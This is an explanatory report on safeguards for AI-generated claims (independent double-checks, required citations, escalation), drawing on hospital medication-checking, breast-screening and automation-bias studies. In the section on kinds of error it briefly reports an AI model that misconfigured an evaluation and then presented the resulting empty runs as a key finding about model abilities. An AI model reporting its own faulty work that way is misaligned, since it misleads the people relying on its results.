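# Checking AI-generated claims in high-stakes work: independent review, required citations and escalation

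## The errors in AI-generated claims and the three safeguards against them

An AI-generated claim is a statement, score, diagnosis or recommendation from an AI system that someone may act on. Doctors now sign clinic notes that software drafted, lawyers send out contract reviews that began as AI drafts, and staff in public agencies, schools and companies work from AI summaries. Most of this text comes from large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of writing to produce more of it. The text reads fluently whether or not it is true. Some of it is wrong, so organisations add checks before anyone acts on it.

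Three safeguards matter most here. In an independent double-check, a second person or system reaches an answer before seeing the first one, and someone then compares the two. A citation field is a required form entry that links a claim to a passage in a source. An escalation path sends a doubtful case to a named person with the authority to decide it or stop the action. How much each safeguard helps depends on the kind of error.

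### Kinds of error

The best-known kind of error is invention, which researchers usually call hallucination. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) defines it as inaccurate information that appears in the draft note but that nobody discussed in the visit. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, tried an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. They rated 356 drafts and found hallucinations in 41 (11.5%). One draft contained advice on substance abuse that the clinician had never given.

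A major report on AI by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG itself contained AI hallucinations, according to *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists AI errors including a non-existent reduced fare for bereaved passengers and non-existent precedents that lawyers have put before courts.

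A model can also misuse real information. The Davis physicians counted 33 drafts (9.3%) with real information from the visit that the scribe had misattributed or wrongly included. One draft listed the spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a heart clinic's draft that advised the patient to continue chemotherapy when the patient had only mentioned a history of cancer treatment. When the source is a document, this kind of error produces an unsupported citation, in which the reference exists but does not support the claim. Unsupported citations are harder to spot than fabricated ones because a search will find the source, so someone has to open and read it to discover the error.

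Omissions were the most common fault at Davis, occurring in 64 drafts (18%). They also cause much of the harm. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 real cases in which one doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm, and more than 80% of the models' severe errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. A reviewer could find every sentence of such advice correct and approve it despite the omission.

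Other studies of medical notes differ on whether omissions or false entries are more common. Asgari and colleagues, whose results appear in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, examined 12,999 sentences and found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. But in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that took medication histories from video as well as sound made 46 errors in 2,160 data points. Only ten were omissions, and the other 36 were wrong entries, including a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergy. The type of input a system receives evidently affects the kinds of errors it makes, so the mix of errors at one clinic is a poor guide to the mix at another.

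Out-of-date information is harder to notice. A school office might ask an assistant for a pupil's exam arrangements and be told that the pupil gets extra time, when the school has replaced that arrangement with a separate room since last year. The answer was once true and its source is genuine. Bengio and colleagues note that reliance on old information may show up only in real use, so testing before launch can miss it.

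Another type of error is the plausible wrong judgement, in which the conclusion is wrong even though the facts may all be right. The consulting firm BCG gives a hypothetical example of a public agency's system for screening permit applications. The system answers "yes, complete" because the application and both supporting documents are on file, although one of the documents may itself be incomplete. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a real example from the research group Epoch AI, which tested models on its own staff's work. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit on output length that was too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of runs returned no answer. Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Checking the 22% figure against the data would not have revealed the mistake, because the figure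 was correct.

### From draft to correction

One of the Davis drafts included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not part of the physician's plan. Suppose a clinic with all three safeguards received that draft.

The citation field is the first safeguard, and it applies when the note is drafted. Each instruction in the note must cite the moment in the recording when the physician gave it. The physician never gave the aspirin instruction, so the model has no valid passage to cite. If the model leaves the field empty, the software holds back the instruction, but if it cites an unrelated passage, a person has to read the passage and notice the mismatch.

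To check the draft, a second clinician who hasn't seen it listens to the recording and writes down the treatment plan. Aspirin then appears in one plan but not the other. If the clinician had read the draft first, this would be a primed check, which is more exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it.

The escalation path now sends the disagreement to the treating physician, who must strike or confirm the line before the note can be signed. Once signed, the note enters the record and the patient leaves with the instruction.

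If the line gets through all of these checks, it has to be corrected afterwards. A pharmacist or the patient questions the aspirin, someone with authority amends the record, and the clinic tells everyone who may have acted on it. This follows the same escalation path as before, but correcting the line this late is worse than catching it earlier, because the patient may have been taking the tablets for a week.

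A citation field can't catch an omission because there is no claim to cite, so the second clinician's separate list is most likely to reveal it. A field that asked only for a source would miss the school's outdated exam arrangement, but one that also asked for a date might catch it. The permit decision could cite each document on file correctly and still be wrong, so it needs a second reader who opens the documents, or a rule that sends borderline applications to a senior officer.

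### Asking people and building the step in

An organisation can introduce any of these safeguards as a norm or as an enforced step. A norm is a request to staff, for example to verify sources or to get a second opinion when unsure. An enforced step is built into the software. For example, the button that releases a note stays inactive until the second clinician has entered a plan. BCG complains that companies rely on human oversight without designing it. They assign people to watch the output, give them no criteria and no easy way to report a problem, and hold them to efficiency targets that leave little time for reading.

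The Davis pilot illustrates how hard it can be to tell whether people are following a review norm. Physicians were responsible for reviewing each draft before approving it, and the scribe's vendor measured how much they changed. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, and 143 of the 960 notes with individual data (14.9%) had no edits. Physicians found nothing to object to in 68% of the drafts they formally assessed, so many drafts needed no edits, and an unedited note isn't proof of neglect. But it looks the same whether the physician read it closely or not at all.

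Enforcing a step in software solves part of this problem, because it leaves a record that the step took place and requires it even when people are busy. However, software can enforce only what it can detect. It can detect that a citation field contains text, but not whether the person who filled it in read the passage.

### Counting what a check catches

We can compare the safeguards using a hypothetical set of 1,000 AI-drafted claims, 50 of which are wrong. A reviewer goes through them all and flags the ones that look wrong.

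The catch rate is the share of the wrong claims that the reviewer flags, and the miss rate is the rest. A false alarm is a flag on a claim that was right, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right claims that get one. Suppose that the reviewer flags 40 of the 50 wrong claims and 38 of the 950 right ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Right claims | 38 | 912 | 950 |
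| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is 40/50, or 80%, and the miss rate is 20%. The false-alarm rate is 38/950, or 4%. Of the 922 claims that pass, 10 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 5% among all claims to about 1.1% among those that pass. However, someone must now look into 78 flagged claims, nearly half of which are correct.

A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who flagged all 1,000 claims would catch every error without separating the wrong claims from the correct ones.

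### How often current models err

The figure of 50 in 1,000 is a round number, but it isn't far from what the best models manage on some professional tasks. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a test of legal work published by Harvey, a company that sells AI software to lawyers. Each task supplies an instruction and a client's files and requires a finished piece of work for review, much as a large firm would assign it. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) covers 120 unpublished tasks of this type. In November 2026 the leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the individual criteria, which leaves 37 unmet in every 1,000. (A criterion is not quite a claim, since an unmet one can be an omission.) Yet the same model met every criterion on only 27.1% of the tasks.

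The gap between those two percentages comes mostly from compounding. If a model meets each of a task's *n* criteria with probability 0.963, independently of the others, it meets all of them with probability 0.963ⁿ, which is about 27% at *n* = 35. Real criteria are not independent and tasks vary in length, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a document can be almost entirely right and still need a lawyer's review.

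A separate version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, gives a task zero if the work contains a material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 led with a score of 20.8%. It met 94.4% of the criteria and produced 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or roughly one in every 33 tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria but produced 1.68 material hallucinations per task. A buyer who compared the two only on the share of criteria met would pick Muse Spark, which produced over fifty times as many material hallucinations. Both versions of the test use AI models as graders, so the scores include some grading error.

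The spread is wider in medicine. In tests that Wu and colleagues extended into 2026, a model's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the cases.

Models do less well on office and research work. Hong and colleagues found that the two best models met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its own employees. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer models and reported that none of the six reached the employee standard. Epoch did drop one task, making a basic chart, because a model now usually gets it right the first time.

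Some published hallucination rates are easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, gives 4% as the lowest rate. This is the number of wrong answers divided by all the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined, so it is not the share of all answers that were false. A model that answered 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and had a 4% rate would give 12 false answers and leave most of the other 288 questions unanswered.

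Errors are becoming rarer overall, though unevenly. Bengio and colleagues conclude that hallucinations have generally become less likely, but that no combination of methods yet delivers the reliability that critical work requires. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found almost no progress on one narrow fault, naming software packages that do not exist. Across five models, between 3.63% and 5.02% of package mentions had this fault, compared with 3.59% for the best model of 2024. The five did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks the remaining weaknesses of a leading model like Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. That may be true of much everyday use, but on Artificial Analysis' legal tasks, Fable 5.2 at its highest setting still produced 0.75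 material hallucinations per task.

If a better model cuts the 50 wrong claims to 5, and the reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, the reviewer catches 4 errors, misses 1 and raises about 40 false alarms. Only one flag in eleven is then a real error, down from roughly one in two, and errors turn up once in 200 claims instead of once in 20. A reviewer's attention is unlikely to hold steady under those conditions, and Wu and colleagues warn that high accuracy can itself make the remaining errors easier to accept. Reviewers also have no clear point at which to stop looking. In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors That It's Erasing Any Productivity* (Wilkins, 2026), the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh points out that people checking AI work "do not know whether an error exists, where it might be" or what it might look like.

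With the better model, a reviewer who caught nothing would let 5 wrong claims through, half as many as the careful reviewer missed with the older model. By count alone, the better model does more good than the check did, so the case for keeping a reviewer has to rest on volume and on how serious the remaining errors are. The Davis pilot produced 7,545 notes from 31 physicians in two months. If 5 in every 1,000 contained a serious error, that would be about 38 notes. A reviewer looking for them would spend less time on obvious fabrications and more on omissions and premature conclusions.

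## Independent double-checks: how a second check works and what hospital studies found

For decades, hospitals have had a second nurse check high-risk medicines before the first nurse gives them. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, traces the practice to the United States in the 1960s, when hospitals borrowed the engineering principle of redundancy without testing whether it reduced errors on wards. Researchers have since tested it, and their studies are the best available evidence on what a second person adds, although they did not involve AI.

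### Running the check

In an independent double-check on a hospital ward, two nurses each work from the original evidence, the prescription. The first nurse reads it, calculates the dose and fills the syringe. The second nurse reads it without hearing the first nurse's figure, writes down a dose, and only then compares it with the syringe. If the two disagree, both nurses return to the prescription, because they know someone is wrong but not who.

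For *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, Appelbaum, Clarke and colleagues (2019) filmed hospital teams treating a mannequin as a critically ill baby. In one case, the doctors ordered two 32 mg doses of thiopentone, an anaesthetic. A nurse read the line above on the chart, which gave the dose of another drug, and the team prepared and gave two 160 mg doses. A second nurse who hears "160 mg of thiopentone" can look at the syringe, find 160 mg and agree, while one who starts from the chart has another chance to read the right line.

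The wording of a single question can turn a second check into a primed check. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) quotes a medication safety officer who suspected that nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?" rather than "what is this?" Of the 82 English hospital policies in the study, 52 (63%) required independence, but only 21 (26%) explained how to achieve it or why it matters. One of those 21 required the second person to "not confirm the first person's answer until after they have performed the calculation".

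Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag of chemotherapy. Deciding whether the prescription suits the patient takes critical thinking, which Pfeiffer treats as a different activity. If the doctor prescribed the wrong dose and the first nurse copied it accurately, a second nurse who only compares the label with the prescription will find that they match.

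### The arithmetic of two checkers

In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a reviewer who misses 20% of the wrong ones leaves 10 errors. If a second reviewer with the same miss rate also checks all 1,000 claims, and the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, the probability that both miss a given error is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. In that case, 2 of the 50 errors remain.

But checkers often have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to miss the same things. The chance that both miss an error is then:

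P(both miss) = m₁·m₂ + r·√(m₁(1−m₁)·m₂(1−m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two reviewers' miss rates, and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the reviewers miss exactly the same errors. The term m₁·m₂ is the chance that both miss an error if their misses are unrelated, and the rest of the formula adjusts for the correlation. With both miss rates at 0.2 and r at 0.5, the chance is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, so 6 of the 50 errors get past both reviewers.

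| Correlation r | Chance that both miss | Errors left out of 50 | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 6 | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 10 | 0% |

Keeping the reviewers apart does not bring r down to zero, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose that 25 of the 50 errors are obvious and both reviewers catch them, while each reviewer misses 40% of the other 25. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, but both miss 16% of the hard errors, which leaves 4 errors instead of 2. Shared evidence has a similar effect, since two nurses who consult the same outdated dosing table will get the same wrong dose. Priming adds further overlap, which is the part an independent procedure can remove.

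The correlation can also fall below zero if the reviewers look for different faults. One reviewer might check every sentence of a clinic note against the recording and would likely miss omissions. Another might list what the note should contain and would likely miss small distortions. Each would then catch some of the errors the other misses.

A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 4% of the 950 correct claims, and their false alarms are unrelated, the total rises from 38 to about 74. Breast screening involves the same trade-off. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms (breast X-rays). The first readers recalled 2,928 women for further tests and found 616 cancers. Second readers, who could not see those decisions, recalled another 612 women and found another 82 cancers. The second readers therefore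 found one additional cancer for every 7.5 additional women recalled, while the first readers found one for every 4.8 women recalled.

### What nurses do when a policy demands independence

In 2016 Westbrook's team studied double-checking at a children's hospital in Sydney and published the results in 2021. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children, and recorded what was given and how the nurses checked it. A reviewer who did not know which doses nurses had double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' charts.

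Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses carried out 36 independent checks (1.0%) and 3,296 primed ones (92.5%), and left the check incomplete or skipped it for the other 231 doses (6.5%). The policy set out each nurse's role step by step, with a flow chart, and told nurses not to share details beforehand.

Other hospitals have similar trouble. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skip or shorten checks when colleagues interrupt them, no second nurse is free, the workload is heavy, the medication room is crowded or the risk seems low. In one British children's hospital, nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but independently checked the dose calculation, the step where a fresh answer is most useful, in fewer than a third of cases. Training combined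 with reminders improved adherence in some studies, as did audits using barcode records, although Zhao and colleagues found the evaluations limited and inconsistent.

A record can show a completed check when nobody has checked anything. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration* (Eze, Marufu and colleagues, 2025) includes a study of South African intensive care units in which nurses took the label to colleagues and asked for a second signature without checking the drug or the chart. Of the 48 medication safety officers who answered Halligan and colleagues' survey, only 4% thought practice in their hospitals always followed the policy.

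### Whether double-checking reduces errors

In the Sydney study, double-checking was not significantly associated with errors among the doses that required it. The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. These rates are high because the study counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except errors of timing. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), where a figure below 1 means lower odds of an error with a double-check.

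That interval is wide because only 231 doses lacked a complete check, so primed checks may still have done some good. But it does rule out a large effect. If second nurses had caught half of the errors, the rate would have fallen from 71 to about 36 per 100, an odds ratio of roughly 0.23, which is outside the interval. We can't tell from the study whether independent checks work, because it included only 36 of them, too few to analyse.

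The result was different for the other 1,577 doses, where policy did not require a double-check but nurses requested one for 416 of them. The error rate was 29 per 100 for those 416 doses and 37 per 100 for the rest, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95). Only seven of the 416 checks were independent, so independence can't explain the difference.

Voluntary checks were not assigned at random, so the difference in results between voluntary and compulsory checks may not be due to the checks themselves. Nurses were more likely to ask for a check when they were not multitasking, and a nurse with time to find a colleague may also have had time to prepare the dose carefully. The analysis adjusted for 13 recorded characteristics, but not for how careful a nurse was or whether a particular dose looked odd. The bias could also run the other way. If nurses asked for help with doses they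 already doubted, those doses were more error-prone and the analysis understates the benefit of checking them.

Second checks took the checking nurse an average of 6.4 minutes each, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. That came to an estimated 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital, not counting the time nurses spent looking for a colleague.

Earlier research had not settled the question either. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) found 13 studies for their review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, and rated three as good. One of the three linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors, one found no association, and one measured only how often nurses complied. No study measured harm to patients. Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that double-checking reduces errors compared with a single check.

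The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, objected in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, which counts both of the good studies that tested effectiveness as positive. The two sides seem to differ over a simulation by Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*. Seven of 21 pairs of nurses who double-checked detected a dosing error, compared with two pairs in the single-check group. That favours double-checking, but the numbers are small and two-thirds of the double-checking pairs missed the error. ISMP adds that double-checking did clearly better on a simpler error, a wrong vial.

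ISMP also notes that all seven studies in the review that tested effectiveness favoured double-checking. That is some evidence of a benefit, but several of the studies were weak, and we can infer little about the size of the effect from its direction alone. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. If each check took 6.4 minutes, as in Sydney, preventing one error at that rate would take about 124 hours of nursing time. That could be worthwhile for a drug where an error might be fatal, but it is hard to justify for a low-risk product such as a vitamin tablet.

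The two sides are closer in practice than this dispute suggests. ISMP recommends only a few double-checks, at the most dangerous points, rather than one for every high-risk drug or every child. It also says hospitals should first consider stronger measures, such as barcode scanning and software that blocks unsafe orders.

In the simulated resuscitations, Appelbaum and colleagues identified 29 errors that the teams had made before the double-check and could still have stopped. All 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases the nurses checked the faulty step but did not notice the fault, and in the other 15 they did not check that step. A checklist could help with the skipped steps, but not with faults that nurses miss when they do check. The study counted a medication error only once the patient had received the drug, which leaves out any mistake that a double-check stopped, so these figures don't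 mean that double-checks catch nothing.

### Enforced independence and diffusion of responsibility

Nurses so rarely check independently on wards that Westbrook's team ran a simulation that required it. In the trial, published in 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared and gave medicines that contained seeded errors, which are mistakes planted to test whether people find them. The nurses used both single-checking and independent double-checking, in random order. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double-checks caught 77.7%, but the double-checks took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

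The second check helped, but less than simple multiplication would predict. Two nurses who each miss 33.7% of errors would together miss 11.4% if their misses were unrelated, but the pairs missed 22.3%. With these figures, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.49, even though the nurses checked separately. This assumes the nurses performed as well in pairs as alone, which some apparently did not.

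Double-checking helped only experienced nurses, whose catch rate rose from 63.2% with single-checking to 82.5% with double-checking. Among nurses with less than five years' experience, the rate went from 73.0% to 67.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Correlated errors cannot explain a fall, because even a second nurse who found nothing new would leave the catch rate unchanged. Unless the fall was due to chance, the first nurse must have been catching less. The trial found direct signs of this, since less experienced nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first checker in a pair.

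When two people share a check, each can feel less responsible for the result and count on the other to catch what they miss. This is called diffusion of responsibility, and the drop in effort that can follow is called social loafing. Halligan and colleagues quote one safety officer who worried that each nurse relies more on the other's check than on their own, which gives both a false sense of security.

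A modest drop in effort can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose our two reviewers relax and each one's miss rate rises from 20% to 35%, with r still at 0.5. Together they then miss about 24% of the errors, or around 12 of the 50, compared with 10 for one attentive reviewer working alone.

Differences in rank can also weaken a double-check. In the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, some second nurses reassured a colleague who had rightly raised a concern. Recording each person's answer before they talk would at least preserve the junior nurse's doubt. It might not restore the lost effort, because the less experienced nurses in the 2026 trial did worse as first checkers even though the checks were separate.

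Westbrook concludes that hospitals should end blanket requirements for double-checks and let nurses decide when to ask for one. The article cites a children's intensive care unit in the United States that dropped mandatory double-checks for high-risk medicines. Errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 patients. This is encouraging, though other changes over the period could have hidden an effect. Halligan, Baxter and colleagues (2025) describe a five-year programme in England that will include a stronger test, a trial of replacing double-checks with a supported single check.

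### Independent and primed readers in breast screening

Breast screening allows a comparison that was not possible in the ward studies, because many second readers can see the first reader's decision and many cannot. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the mammograms of 1,119,191 women in England. For about a third of the women, the software hid the first reader's decision from the second. When the readers disagreed, a third reader or a group decided.

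Second readers were more likely to agree with a decision to recall when they could see it. Of the women whom the first reader recalled at their first screening, second readers also recalled 74.7% when the decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. But when the first reader had seen nothing suspicious, second readers recalled 2.3% of women either way. So seeing the first reader's decision mostly led second readers to endorse recalls, which then went ahead without the discussion that a disagreement would have triggered.

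The effect on patients was less clear. Cancer detection was 0.88% with the first reader's decision hidden and 0.86% with it visible, a difference that could be due to chance. A slightly higher share of recalled women had cancer when the decision was hidden, 22.1% compared with 20.6%. However, first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was working blind. The second reader's decision can't have influenced them because it hadn't been made yet, so some of the difference must come from the screening centres themselves. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study of programmes without a third reader, in which independent reading detected 83% of cancers and primed reading detected 76%, but independent reading led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

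### Applying this to AI drafts

A double-check of an AI draft is independent only if at least one reviewer works from the original evidence before reading the draft, like the second clinician in the aspirin example. If both reviewers start from the draft, it primes them both, even if they never speak to each other.

Independence is easier to enforce in software than on a ward, where two nurses stand over the same syringe. The English screening system shows only the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. A clinic could similarly hide an AI draft until the reviewer has saved a plan. This solves the problem that made the Sydney policy fail, although a hurried reviewer could still save a careless answer to see the draft.

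The correlation formula also applies to AI drafts, but the hospitals' catch rates do not. A dose usually has one right answer, which a second nurse can work out in a few minutes. A ten-page contract review contains hundreds of claims and has many acceptable versions, so writing a second one would mean repeating most of the work. Comparing the two would also show many differences in wording that don't matter. It makes more sense to ask the second person for the few answers that would change what happens next, such as the diagnosis, the amount payable or whether an application is complete.

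Errors are also rarer in good AI drafts than they were in the Sydney study. Suppose the first reviewer misses one of the 5 wrong claims that the better model from earlier makes in 1,000. A second reviewer would have an 80% chance of catching it if r is 0, and a 40% chance if r is 0.5. At 6.4 minutes per claim, the second review would take between 130 and 270 hours for each additional error caught. Few organisations would spend that much time on routine correspondence, though some would for a chemotherapy dose.

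The hospital studies provide little evidence about how people respond when the first answer comes from a machine. A junior nurse may defer to a senior one because of rank. Software has no rank, but people may trust it for other reasons. Trials that gave doctors wrong AI advice test people's response to a machine's answer more directly.

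## People reviewing AI drafts: why errors get through and what helps

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Someone who reviews an AI draft is therefore in much the same position as a nurse doing a primed check.

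### How a draft misleads its reader

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the reviewer accepts an incorrect output from the system. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

Omission errors get less attention, but they can be just as serious. In one study in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The cancers were the same, so case difficulty can't explain the drop. The study was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop in an ordinary clinic could be quite different.

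A written draft also has an anchoring effect, meaning people stay close to the first answer they see. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports an experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture. Business researchers received ChatGPT text for two company profiles and could use as much of it as they liked. Their final versions were 60% to 80% identical to the draft. Keeping good text is reasonable, but someone who edits a draft mostly thinks about the sentences in it, and participants who worked from a plain draft noticed only 17% of the information it had left out.

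In a study by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors and roughly the same share of the planted omissions.

### Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

People searching for something miss a larger share of it when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the proportion of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1% and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

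As targets become rarer, people want more evidence before they flag one, which psychologists call a criterion shift. Boredom may also play a part in what they miss. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled data missed more targets as targets became rarer, but they also raised fewer false alarms, which inattention alone would not explain. Caruso, Fox and colleagues examine the criterion shift in a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026).

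In the earlier example, a better model makes 5 errors in 1,000 claims instead of 50. If errors this rare doubled the reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 40%, the reviewer would catch 3 of the 5 and miss 2, instead of catching 4 and missing 1. The doubling is an assumption. In much of this research, people look for objects in images, and the effect on someone reading a contract could be larger or smaller.

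The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe's team tried, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, and it also increased false alarms.

Adding reviewers can make things worse if the majority decides. In one of the labelling experiments, individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of items contained one, and pooling more judgements did not reduce the miss rate. If three reviewers each miss 60% of errors independently, a majority will miss a given error about 65% of the time. If a flag from any one reviewer is enough, the error gets through only when all three miss it, about 22% of the time. That rule produces more false alarms, but it suits rare and serious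 errors better than a majority vote.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that tested whether training protects doctors from wrong AI advice. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore suggestions from ChatGPT. Half received error-free suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in graded the diagnostic reasoning.

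The physicians given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on average and those given flawed suggestions scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-suggestion group. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the adjusted gap on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

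However, the control group also had AI advice, which was correct, so the trial doesn't show how either group would have done without AI. Some of the 14 points may reflect help that the group given wrong advice did not get, and the rest may be harm. Other research suggests that at least part of it is harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline.

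Doctors can make the same mistake as an AI system without having seen its suggestion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 consultations that 13 family doctors in Spain held with simulated patients. An AI system produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them only in a randomly chosen subset. When the system's suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The matches without visible suggestions are an example of correlated errors, in which the doctors and the software get the same cases wrong. The 17-point difference may be due to automation bias, but it could also be due to chance (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). Overall, seeing the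 suggestions helped. The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% of the others.

The largest effects come from an experiment with mammograms. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Next to each image was a rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results:

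| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Sánchez cautions against applying these figures to real clinics. The AI product did not exist, no patient depended on the ratings, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use.

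### An experiment with 2,784 reviewers

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to everyday office work. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure described as correct "according to the AI", although the researchers had written the figures. This should have been an easy kind of review because the evidence was on the same screen.

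The workers caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules for what counts as a valid figure. They had all read those rules in a tutorial, and the rules also appeared at the bottom of every screen. A reviewer who can match numbers but doesn't understand the subject will evidently miss many of the plausible but wrong judgements that current models make.

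Reviewers spent almost the same time on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), so a manager could not have told from the time per screen which errors they had noticed. Reviewers who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Those who began with three wrong figures did about as well afterwards as those who began with three right ones.

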